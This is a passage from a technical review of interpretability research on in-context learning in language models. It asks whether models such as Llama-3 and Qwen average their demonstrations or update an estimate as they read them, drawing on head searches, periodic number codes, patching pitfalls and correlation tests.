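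In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) tested whether injecting a single vector reproduces the effect. They recorded the residual stream at the verb of a sentence that followed several others, all sharing one verb and form. They averaged it over ten such prompts and added the result at the verb of a sentence with nothing before it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, vectors from layer 15 onward shifted the model's preference toward the form in the original prompts. But the slope was now upward, with verbs that favored the "to" form pushing the model further toward it. Error-driven learning predicts the reverse.

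The vectors did contain information about the error, defined as the verb's bias minus the form shown. When the experimenters edited that information directly, preferences shifted by graded amounts, as an error-driven rule predicts. The information did not produce error-driven behavior without those edits. Zhou and colleagues note that the error variable largely reflects which form the earlier sentences used, and that vectors from other positions might do better. Their result complicates the arguments on both sides, because a readable error signal is weak evidence for state if the model doesn't use it, and a task vector that makes the model do the task may still miss part of how the demonstrations changed its behavior.

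The strongest internal evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a learner discovers from rewards which actions pay off. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and corrects it by the temporal-difference error:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − old value

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a game with two left-or-right choices per round and a reward only after the second. Over 30 rounds, the model often found the best strategy. Q-learning fitted its choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards, with a misfit score of 2,729 against 2,864.

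To examine the model's internal representations, the experimenters trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express the residual stream as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error and jumped when they changed the rewards or the effects of the choices mid-game. Setting that feature to zero before each choice made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature in the same layer that was least related to the error did not make the model play less like a Q-learner. Forcing the error feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of both action values and errors in later representations.

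This is an error signal that depends on earlier parts of the prompt, and the model's behavior depends on it. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, so the feature is at best a rough copy of the error. The game also calls for such a signal, since the value of the first choice depends on what the second one has earned, whereas add-k does not require a model to compare a pair with earlier ones. Llama at 8 billion parameters, the size Hu and colleagues studied, played the game at about chance level.

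### Refinement from layer to layer

A model can also correct an estimate without going through the pairs in order. In gradient descent with several steps, each step improves the fit to all pairs at once, and von Oswald and colleagues show that K stacked layers of linear attention can carry out K steps. The first step, taken from zero, is the average described in the previous section. Later steps work on the residuals, which are the parts of the outputs that the current rule fails to explain:

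w ← w + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ

The two demonstrations x₁ = (1, 0) with output 1 and x₂ = (1, 1) with output 3 follow the linear rule with weights w = (1, 2).

| Step | Residuals before the step | w after the step | Distance from (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | (2, 1.5) | 1.12 |
| 2 | −1 and −0.5 | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.79 |
| 3 | −0.25 and 0.5 | (1.375, 1.5) | 0.63 |

The first pair raises w in step 1 and lowers it in step 2, because the two pairs together have pushed the prediction for x₁ to 2 when its output is 1. This is self-correction, and each pair's contribution after step 1 depends on the other pair. But neither pair is processed before the other, and swapping them changes only the order of the residuals in the table. Finding signals that offset one another across layers therefore does not show that an estimate is passed from pair to pair.

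Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with two and five layers of linear attention on regression problems. The models beat plain gradient descent with one step per layer and closely matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. This transformation shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which the prompt's inputs vary most, which makes the following steps more effective. The researchers limit their conclusions to small transformers and simple regression problems.

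Their construction lets every demonstration draw on every other, whereas in a standard language model the first pair can't use the second. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out what this restriction does to the same linear attention layers. Each position j now has its own weight vector wⱼ, fitted to pairs 1 to j. As the number of layers grows, these vectors settle at values that satisfy

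wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ·xⱼ₊₁) xⱼ₊₁ / |xⱼ₊₁|²

This is an error-driven update that takes the pairs in order. The layers still only refine a fit, but because each position attends only to the pairs up to its own, the result is the same as if the model had carried an estimate from pair to pair. In the two-pair example, unrestricted attention converges to the true (1, 2). With the restriction, the estimate is (1, 0) after the first pair and (2, 1) after the second. With the pairs in reverse order, the final estimate is (1, 1.5).

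In the add-k task, if each pair's difference is treated as an output and every input is the constant 1, the settled estimate is the last difference shown. For the differences 7, 7, 12, 7 and 7, the five pairs contribute 7, 0, 5, −5 and 0, so the fourth pair completely cancels the third pair's error. If the 12 comes last, the estimate is 12. One layer of the same construction, at rate 1, gives the plain average of 8. The two cases use the same architecture and the same formula for each layer, and differ only in depth.

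Ordinary transformers need not follow this construction, but Ding and colleagues found that the restriction hurts performance. In 24-layer softmax models trained on linear regression, the mean squared error was 0.016 with the restriction and 0.0025 without it. They also trained three language models each way. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, the largest scored 30.5% with the restriction and 39.5% without it when given five demonstrations. The MMLU gap may have other causes, since unrestricted attention could also help a model process the question itself.

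In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained softmax transformers, with the usual restriction against looking ahead, on eight-dimensional regression using up to 40 pairs. Their 16-layer model agreed with least squares, the best fit to all the pairs so far, to within a squared error of 0.01. One pass of gradient descent through the pairs in order, the simplest form of the error-driven update, matched the model much less well. So a model that can't look ahead may still learn to answer as if it had fitted all the pairs together. Among shallower models, those with one layer came closest to one gradient step, and those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression.

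Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that read a given quantity from a model's internal vectors. In a four-dimensional problem, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the one-step average up to a constant, became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This is consistent with the model pooling the pairs first and refining the result in later layers. For the first few pairs, the probes found the current estimate mainly at the latest pair's output, where a running estimate would be. But the model was trained to make a prediction after every pair, so it would need an estimate at each stage even if it pooled the pairs afresh each time. The probe results also don't show whether the model uses these estimates at later positions.

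A more general result seems at first to favor updating. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of context on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the weights of its multi-layer perceptron. Let a be the attention output for the query alone, a′ the output when demonstrations precede it, and W the perceptron's first weight matrix. Then, leaving out the residual connection,

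Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

ΔW changes with each token added to the prompt, and the paper describes these changes as a form of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position, to later blocks and to blocks with layer normalization. But the equation holds for any a′, including one that a head computed by plain averaging, so it describes the context's effect without giving a reason to prefer either account of how the model produced it.

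### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating can process demonstrations one at a time, yet their order doesn't affect the final result. The learner starts with a probability for each possible rule, multiplies it by how likely the first demonstration is under that rule, and rescales the results to sum to 1. It then updates these probabilities in the same way for each later demonstration. Order doesn't matter because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same product.

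Suppose k is either 7 or 12, equally likely at first, and each pair shows the true k nine times in ten and the other value otherwise. Every 7 multiplies the odds in favor of 7 by nine, and every 12 divides them by nine. If the pairs show 7, 7, 12, 7 and 7, the odds after each pair are 9, 81, 9, 81 and 729 to 1. With the 12 last, they are 9, 81, 729, 6561 and 729 to 1. The final odds are the same because multiplication doesn't depend on order. Order also doesn't affect the final odds whenever the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

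When a number is estimated from observations with normally distributed noise, the Bayesian estimate follows the error-driven update with a falling rate. If the prior is centered on 0, the rate at pair t is 1/(t + σ²/τ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the prior. A very broad prior gives a rate of 1/t, which makes the estimate the ordinary mean. If the two variances are equal, the estimate from the values 7, 7, 12, 7 and 7 is 40/6, or about 6.67, whatever their order. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a few transformer layers can perform one such update for ridge regression, which is the Bayesian estimate for linear rules with normal noise. Repeating the update for each pair requires a number of layers proportional to the number of pairs.

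The odds example also shows why it is hard to decide what counts as state. In log odds, each 7 adds the same amount whatever came before it, so the procedure is a plain sum. In terms of probability, the first 7 raises the chance of k = 7 from 50% to 90%, but the second raises it only to 98.8%, so the second signal's effect seems to depend on the first. If later demonstrations change the output probabilities less, that does not show that the model reads them differently.

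Exact Bayesian updating can also be tested by drawing a possible next data point from a model's own predictions, adding it to the prompt and having the model predict again. Averaged over many such draws, the new prediction should match the original, because the model has received no new information. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found violations of it in leading model families of the time, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) likewise reports that pretrained models don't generally satisfy the identities of exact Bayesian prediction. These results are evidence against exact Bayesian updating, but they don't distinguish between a cruder running estimate and an average with unequal weights.

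### A model built with a recurrent state

Some systems carry an estimate forward by design. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model of 150 million parameters with a recurrent memory S that each demonstration D updates:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

The trained function U can use the current memory when it processes the next demonstration. After the last demonstration, the model takes the query and repeatedly transforms a separate set of internal vectors, using the finished memory each time, and then produces an answer. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Engdahl and colleagues point out a special case, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + U(Dₜ), in which each demonstration adds a term that doesn't depend on the memory. The memory is then a running sum, which is the same as plain averaging up to a constant factor, so a recurrent memory allows stateful computation but doesn't guarantee it.

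ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a transformation that the solver must apply exactly to a new grid. With two attempts allowed, BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%) at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. A low-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2%, but at a listed cost of $0.04. On ConceptARC, which groups similar puzzles by concept and gives three test grids for each, BDH-CQ solved 78% of the grids but got all three right in only 59% of the puzzles. It solved one or two of the three in 52 of the 160 puzzles, so what it took from those demonstrations did not work as one consistent rule.

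In further tests, BDH-CQ learned new color codes, in which each color stands for another, with no errors in 96 outputs, even with eight colors to match. After demonstrations of sorting at most four bars by height, it did well with up to five bars but solved only 1 of 24 problems with eight. On another set of 24 eight-bar problems, adding one eight-bar demonstration raised its correct answers from 0 to 13.

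These results show that a model with a recurrent memory can learn tasks from demonstrations, but not how much the dependence on the previous memory state, Sₜ₋₁, contributes. The scores measure the whole system, which also processes the query repeatedly and ranks candidate answers. The exact update rule is proprietary. The results also don't show what Llama-3 does with an add-k prompt, since a transformer has no memory that it can rewrite at each demonstration.

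### Predictions that separate the accounts

Cutting the links between demonstrations should greatly change the output of a model that relies on error-driven updates. Suppose five pairs all show 7, the update rate at pair t is 1/t, and the final arrow adds up the contributions. Normally the contributions are 7, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which total 7. Without the links, every pair corrects a starting estimate of 0, so the contributions become 7, 3.5, 2.33, 1.75 and 1.4, which total about 16. If the arrow instead reads only the estimate at the last pair, it gets 1.4. Plain averaging gives 7 with or without the links.

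A real model may be less brittle. It could also lose accuracy without the links between demonstrations because those links carry information about the format and the kind of task. To support the view that the model corrects its estimate as it reads, an experiment must also find signals that change in the right direction when an earlier demonstration changes.

| | Plain averaging | Reweighted averaging | State |
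|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the demonstrations | Matters only through weights set by position | May also matter if a pair's weight depends on which pairs precede it | Usually matters, but not for updates such as the one at rate 1/t |
| Changing an earlier pair | Leaves later signals and their weights alone | Can change the weights of later signals, but not the signals | Changes later signals; under self-correction, they offset the earlier error |
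| Cutting links between demonstrations | No effect | No effect if the final token sets the weights; otherwise the weights change | Changes later signals and lowers accuracy where the task depends on them |

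## How Llama-3 finds and stores the number to add

To tell whether a model averages its demonstrations or updates an estimate with each one, we first need to know which of its internal vectors hold the estimate. Hu and colleagues found these vectors in Llama-3-8B-instruct for add-k, the task of adding a constant k to the input. They narrowed the search from 1,024 attention heads to three, and then from the 128 dimensions of each head's output to six. Their prompts had five demonstrations each, with k from 1 to 30.

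### A search over all heads at once

Hu and colleagues started their search from function vectors. For each head and each k, they averaged the head's output at the final arrow over 100 five-shot prompts, which had random demonstrations and used each query value from 1 to 100 once. This average is the head vector, written uₕ,ₖ for head h. To test a set of heads, they summed the head vectors for one k and added the sum to the residual stream about a third of the way up the layers, at the arrow of a prompt with no demonstrations, such as "60→". The test succeeds if the model then answers 60 + k. Guessing among the thirty values of k would succeed about 3% of the time.

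Todd and colleagues had ranked heads by the effect of each one alone. In add-k, the top ten heads on that ranking reach an accuracy of only 0.05, and the top 33 reach 0.31. A head that helps only in combination with others will score low when tested by itself, which may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues instead gave every head a coefficient cₕ between 0 and 1 and adjusted all 1,024 coefficients together, leaving the model's own weights alone:

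vₖ(c) = Σₕ cₕ uₕ,ₖ

loss(c) = average over k and x of ℓ(x, x + k; vₖ(c)) + λ Σₕ cₕ

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, x + k, after the experimenters add vₖ(c) to the prompt "x→". The last term, with λ = 0.05, penalizes every head in use and so pushes the coefficients of unhelpful heads to zero.

Of the 1,024 heads, 33 ended with coefficients above 0.2, and 21 of those reached the maximum of 1. The other 991 all fell below 0.01. When Hu and colleagues summed the 33 head vectors without the coefficients, accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the full five-shot prompt. Only 13 of these heads were also among the top 33 on the older ranking.

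Because the search optimizes accuracy, it could have found coefficients that work only for particular values of k. To guard against this, Hu and colleagues ran the search on 25 of the 30 tasks and kept five for testing. With the weighted sum of heads, accuracy on those five was 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the full prompts. On new queries for the other 25 tasks, it was 0.83, compared with 0.89. The heads therefore carry k in a form that extends to values the search never used.

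### Three heads, and what remains without them

Hu and colleagues tested which of the 33 heads carry k by replacing head vectors, layer by layer, with their mean over all 30 values of k. The table gives the accuracy when only some layers' heads keep their information about k.

| Heads that keep their information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 0.85 |
| Those in layers 13 and 15 | 0.83 |
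| Those in layer 15 | 0.71 |
| Those in layer 13 | 0.27 |
| Those in layer 14 | 0.03 |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the usable information about k is in two layers. Three heads contribute most of it, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13. Accuracy was still 0.79 when the outputs of the other thirty heads were replaced with their means.

The output of the three heads is enough to supply k, given the information from the other thirty that doesn't depend on k. Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these three heads in ordinary five-shot prompts. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.43.

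That is a large drop for three heads out of 1,024. But 0.43 is far above the 0.03 expected from guessing, so the model must still be getting k from somewhere. The remaining significant heads are not an obvious source, since accuracy with their usual outputs is only 0.05 when the heads in layers 13 and 15 lose their information about k. Those remaining heads, or heads the search did not select, may change their outputs when the three no longer supply k, a kind of compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda described in other circuits. The search can also leave out a head that carries k but adds little to the selected set, because its penalty favors small sets.

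Another possibility is that the model uses a route the search didn't cover, because the search only used head vectors from the final arrow. The model could also gather information about k at the query number, the token just before that arrow, and a later head could move it to the arrow. This route might combine the demonstrations differently from the three heads. Measurements of the three heads therefore describe the main route found so far, but they don't explain how the model still gets some answers right after the ablation.

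### Six directions per head

Each head in this model produces a vector of 128 numbers before its output enters the residual stream. For each of the three heads, Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the thirty head vectors, one per k, to find the directions along which they vary most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variance between tasks. When they kept only the part of each head vector that lies in those six directions, accuracy with the three heads fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

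As k goes from 1 to 30, Llama-3's head vectors rise and fall repeatedly along the leading directions, instead of growing steadily along one direction. Hu and colleagues searched for sine waves that they could reproduce as linear combinations of the six coordinates, and found six with a low error. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A coordinate with period 10 has the same value for k = 3, 13 and 23, so it can indicate the units digit but not the tens. A coordinate with period 2 separates odd from even.

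This suggests that a four-dimensional part represents the units digit (periods 2, 5, 10 and 10) and a two-dimensional part represents the rough size of k (periods 25 and 50). The evidence for a period of 50 is weak, because such a wave completes only 0.6 of a cycle between 1 and 30. The data therefore never show it repeating, and any smooth curve of a similar shape would fit about as well. The evidence for the short periods is much stronger, since a wave with period 10 completes three cycles in the same range.

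Hu and colleagues tested the division into units and magnitude parts by editing the head vectors. Keeping only the units part should preserve the answer's units digit even if the tens go wrong, and removing that part should do the reverse. Both predictions held for the strongest head. With only the units part, the model often got the answer wrong but seldom got the units digit wrong. Without that part, almost all the wrong answers came from errors in the units digit. The corresponding tests also supported the magnitude part, though the evidence was somewhat weaker for the third head.

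The evidence for the parity direction is weaker. Removing it barely increased errors, either in whether the answer was odd or even or in the answer itself. Hu and colleagues suggest that parity may be easy to get right, since a random guess succeeds half the time. This seems insufficient, because a model guessing at random would also be wrong half the time, which would clearly increase errors. A simpler explanation is that the other directions already contain the parity. If the two waves with period 10 are out of step, together they determine the units digit, and therefore whether the number is odd or even.

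### When a successful patch is misleading

These results all rely on changing part of a vector and checking how the answer changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a test can succeed for the wrong reason. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

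Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in a value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch works even though its direction excludes the third unit, the only one the network normally uses. The two runs differ in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch carries part of that difference into the second unit, which is normally dormant.

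Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose between two names. Patching a whole perceptron layer moved the model's preference slightly the wrong way (−8%), but patching a single direction within that layer, chosen by optimization, cut the preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

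Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. It removes 80% of the effect when applied to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. They also note that the patch in GPT-2's perceptron layer changed the model's choice in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Their objection makes the check less reliable for telling good directions from bad ones, but a working patch alone still doesn't show what a model normally uses.

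The problem isn't limited to one kind of direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions regularly produce internal vectors unlike any in ordinary runs. Often this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but sometimes it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

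In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately added such pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Three kinds of added pathway produce visibly abnormal activity in single units. For these, when they optimized a direction for its effect on the answer in a pronoun task, 81–100% of the successful patches depended mainly on an added pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on this kind of abnormal activity, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one restricted search on subject–verb agreement. The danger seems greatest when an optimizer can pick any direction that produces the right answer.

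Hu and colleagues' six directions are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from how the heads' outputs vary in ordinary five-shot prompts, where a dormant direction by definition hardly varies. The choice of heads is more vulnerable, since the search did optimize for the answer. The search also added the heads' output below layer 13, earlier than the three heads normally write it, so the intervening layers could transform it. The ablation in real prompts is the strongest safeguard. Accuracy halves when the three heads are disabled, so the model must normally use them or something that depends on them. The tests on unseen values of k and the removal of the units part add support, but the editing tests used averaged head vectors and are less direct evidence about how a model handles one particular prompt.

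### The same kind of code in ordinary addition

The periodic code is not peculiar to few-shot prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied plain sums such as "a + b =" in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the one Hu and colleagues used. They found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles at once, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a coordinate that grows steadily with the number. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the models could do with the school formula

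cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and its counterpart for the sine. In GPT-J, where they traced the steps in most detail, attention heads bring the codes for a and b to the last token, perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer.

They also tested whether the fitted code contains the information required for addition. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector at its first number with the vector from another sum, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34, the fitted circles and line by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09.

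*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses this machinery even when the answer isn't a number. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The number to add reaches the last token at layer 15, and the perceptron in layer 18 combines it with the other number. In that perceptron, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the combining. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

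Two of Hu and colleagues' three heads are in layer 15 and the third is in layer 13, so they plausibly deliver k to the same place, and in the same format, that the model uses for a number written in the prompt. Add-k prompts don't include k, so the model would first have to compute it. With a circular code, it could do this by subtracting angles, because the angle for 19 minus the angle for 12 is the angle for 7. The match in layers and periods is suggestive, but the two experiments used different versions of Llama-3, and the model might compute the difference in another way.

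Periodic structure alone would be weak evidence for any of this. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in a body of text. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear classifier could read the units digit from the transformer's vectors but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. The peaks come from the data, and a model needs the digits to be separable as well to have a usable code. Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they edited the units part and saw the units digit change.

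### Smaller Llama models and Qwen

Hu and colleagues repeated the search on three more models. In each model, they again narrowed the set to three heads, this time all in one layer. The table gives the accuracy of the full prompt and of function vectors from different sets of heads.

| | Llama-3-8B-instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
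| Top heads from the search | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Three heads | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Top heads on the older ranking | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Both 3-billion-parameter Llama models use the same three heads in layer 14. Six directions again explain most of the variance, and the same six periods fit them.

In these two models, the function vectors scored higher than the prompts they came from. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vector from a single head, multiplied by five, reached 0.95, although the model solves only 64% of the actual prompts. One reason may be that the head vector is an average over 100 prompts, so errors specific to one prompt tend to cancel out. The scaling also makes the signal stronger than normal. A high score for a function vector therefore doesn't mean that the heads produce an equally clean signal within a single prompt, which is where averaging and updating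 differ.

Qwen-2.5-7B fits the account much less well. It scores highest of the four models on the task, at 0.91, but even the top 210 heads from the search reach only 0.34, and the three selected heads reach 0.29. It takes eight directions rather than six to cover about as much of the variance. Only one of the three heads has the periodic pattern. The other two behave differently in each of the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30, with breaks in between.

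Hu and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from tokenization. Qwen splits a number into its digits, so 52 is two tokens, whereas the Llama models use one token for every number below 100. A model that handles the tens digit separately would be expected to show roughly this pattern of breaks at every ten. But splitting numbers doesn't prevent a periodic code, since Fu and colleagues could read units digits almost perfectly from models of many sizes, even for numbers that span several tokens. Qwen and Llama also differ in training data and many other ways. The low scores matter more to the dispute about averaging than their cause does, because they leave most of Qwen's ability at add-k unexplained.

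### Averaging the code works like a vote

Because the code is periodic, averaging the codes from demonstrations that disagree may not give the code for the average number. If one pair has k = 2 and another has k = 8, the mean of the numbers is 5, but the mean of their codes need not resemble the code for 5.

An idealized version of the units code makes this concrete. It is an illustration with made-up equal strengths, not a measurement from Llama-3. Give each k a sine and a cosine with period 10, a sine and a cosine with period 5, and a parity value that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones:

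code(k) = (cos 2πk/10, sin 2πk/10, cos 2πk/5, sin 2πk/5, (−1)ᵏ)

The match between two codes is their inner product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For two numbers that differ by d, it comes to

match(d) = cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/5) + (−1)ᵈ

This is 3 when the units digits agree. For differences of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it is 0.12, 0.5, −2.12, 0.5 and −1. The match of any digit with the average of the codes for 2 and 8 is the mean of its matches with the two:

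| Units digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the average | 0.5 | −1 | 1.75 | −0.44 | 0.5 | −2.12 | 0.5 | −0.44 | 1.75 | −1 |

The average of the codes matches 2 and 8 equally well, and the numerical mean, 5, is the worst match of all ten digits. Each demonstration in effect adds support for its own k, so the k shown by the most pairs matches best. In the earlier prompt whose pairs show 7, 7, 9, 7 and 7, the average matches 7 at 2.5, 9 at 1 and 8 at only 0.12. Plain averaging would therefore recover the correct k here too despite the faulty pair, as it could in Wakayama and Suzuki's design.

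The short periods cause much of this. With the two circles alone, averaging the codes for 6 and 8 would favor 7. The parity value lowers the score for 7 to 0.12, while 6 and 8 each score 1.75. Feucht and colleagues observed a related effect when they disabled just two parity neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbors.

The slow waves behave more like ordinary numbers. On a circle with period 50, the average of the positions for 2 and 8 does point to 5. If we add full circles for periods 25 and 50 to the illustration, at the same strength as the others, they favor 5 over 2 by 0.26, far too little to overcome the gap of 3.87 in the units code. The slow waves do help distinguish 2 from 12 and 22, which the units code cannot do.

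The code that Hu and colleagues fitted is less regular than this. It has only one direction with period 5, not a sine and a cosine. If all the directions were equally strong, 5 would still be the worst match, but for some positions of the wave the best would be 0 rather than 2 or 8. The real directions also differ in strength, and the later layers may not use inner products to select an answer, so how sharply the model votes has to be measured. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that, in simple few-shot tasks, the demonstrations' signals roughly add up, with more weight on the demonstrations that make the task clear.

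The code also changes how a later demonstration could correct an earlier mistake. With plain numbers, if the correct number is 7, a later signal of 5 could make up for an earlier 9, since the two average to 7. In the idealized code, the average of the codes for 9 and 5 has a match score of 1.75 with each of them, but only 0.5 with the code for 7. To cancel a mistaken 9, a later demonstration would have to add a signal that points away from the code for 9.

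## Whether signals from different add-k demonstrations correct one another

The three heads that carry k in Llama-3-8B-instruct write to the final arrow token, and their output there already combines information from all five demonstrations. Averaging and sequential updating can look the same in this combined output, so Hu and colleagues traced it back to the tokens it came from to find out what each demonstration contributes and whether those contributions depend on one another.

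### Splitting a head's output by token

An attention head adds up one term per token, so an experimenter can take its output apart without any approximation. As before, aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, zⱼ is the residual stream there, and W is the head's fixed matrix. If P is the projection onto the head's six directions for k, then

head output · P = Σⱼ aⱼ · zⱼWP

The head extracts the vector zⱼWP from token j, and aⱼ sets how much of it reaches the final arrow. If nearly all of what reaches the arrow comes from one token per demonstration, then zⱼWP at that token is the signal vᵢ in the averaging formula, and aⱼ is the weight wᵢ.

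The identity holds for every head on every prompt, so it is not evidence for either account. It also describes a single finished run. Changing zⱼ normally changes that token's key too, which in turn changes the attention weights on all the tokens.

Hu and colleagues measured the length of zⱼWP and the size of aⱼ at every token of a prompt. Both peak at the output tokens yᵢ. This makes sense because yᵢ is the first token at which the difference yᵢ − xᵢ is available. The heads take much less from the separator that follows, although the difference is available there too.

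### Prompts whose pairs disagree

In an ordinary add-7 prompt, a signal for 7 at the third output might come from the third pair or from the two before it. Hu and colleagues separated these possibilities with mixed-k prompts, in which k changes from pair to pair. In 12→14, 45→53, 3→18, for example, k is 2, then 8, then 15. At each output, they took the inner product of the signal with the head vector for every k from 1 to 30. The k with the highest inner product is the one the signal supports most.

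In all three heads, the signal from each pair peaked at that pair's own difference. In the example, the signal from 3→18 would peak at 15, even though the two pairs before it had differences of 2 and 8.

Separate reading predicts this result. The result is also evidence against one simple form of state, in which each output token holds the running estimate itself. In that case, the signal at the third output would be a blend that supports 2 and 8 as well as 15.

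But the result is compatible with an error-driven update, in which the third pair contributes a correction equal to what it shows minus the estimate so far. Suppose that, in the idealized units code from the previous section, one pair shows 2 and the next shows 5. If the model processes each pair separately, the second signal is the code for 5, whose match score is 3 with 5 and −2.12 with 2. If the second signal is a full correction, it is the code for 5 minus the code for 2, and the scores are 5.12 and −5.12. Both signals match 5 best, but the correction opposes 2 more strongly. Measuring that difference would require changing the earlier pair while keeping the later one fixed, and Hu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

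Hu and colleagues illustrate the result with one random prompt for Llama-3-8B-instruct and one for Qwen-2.5-7B. Five peaks in the right places, out of thirty possible places each, are not luck, so the signals clearly carry the differences. A single prompt can't show how often a peak lands elsewhere, or whether its height depends on what came before. In Qwen, the peaks were sometimes off by 10 or 20, so the units digit was right but the tens digit was wrong. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the way Qwen splits numbers into digits.

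### The correlation test

To look for dependence, Hu and colleagues went back to prompts whose pairs all show the same k, with 100 prompts for each k. At each output, they computed the inner product with the head vector for the correct k, which measures how strongly that position supports the right answer. This value varies between prompts because the inputs vary, and the model may extract k more clearly from 3→10 than from 71→78.

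They took each of the ten possible pairs of the five positions and calculated the correlation between the pair's two numbers over the 100 prompts. They then added up the negative and positive correlations separately and averaged each sum over the thirty values of k. In the table, (15,2) means head 2 in layer 15, and the last column is the total of the two sums.

| Model | Head | Negative sum | Positive sum | Total |
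|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | (15,2) | −2.01 | 0.27 | −1.74 |
| | (15,1) | −1.95 | 0.05 | −1.90 |
| | (13,6) | −0.76 | 0.28 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | (14,1) | −2.12 | 0.23 | −1.89 |
| | (14,2) | −2.07 | 0.05 | −2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | (21,0) | −1.84 | 0.08 | −1.76 |
| | (21,5) | −0.64 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| | (21,2) | −0.37 | 2.62 | +2.25 |

When one demonstration supports the correct k unusually strongly, the others tend to support it less, and vice versa. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later demonstrations correct errors in what the head took from earlier ones. They conclude that in-context learning "goes beyond simple averaging of inputs and has stateful dynamics."

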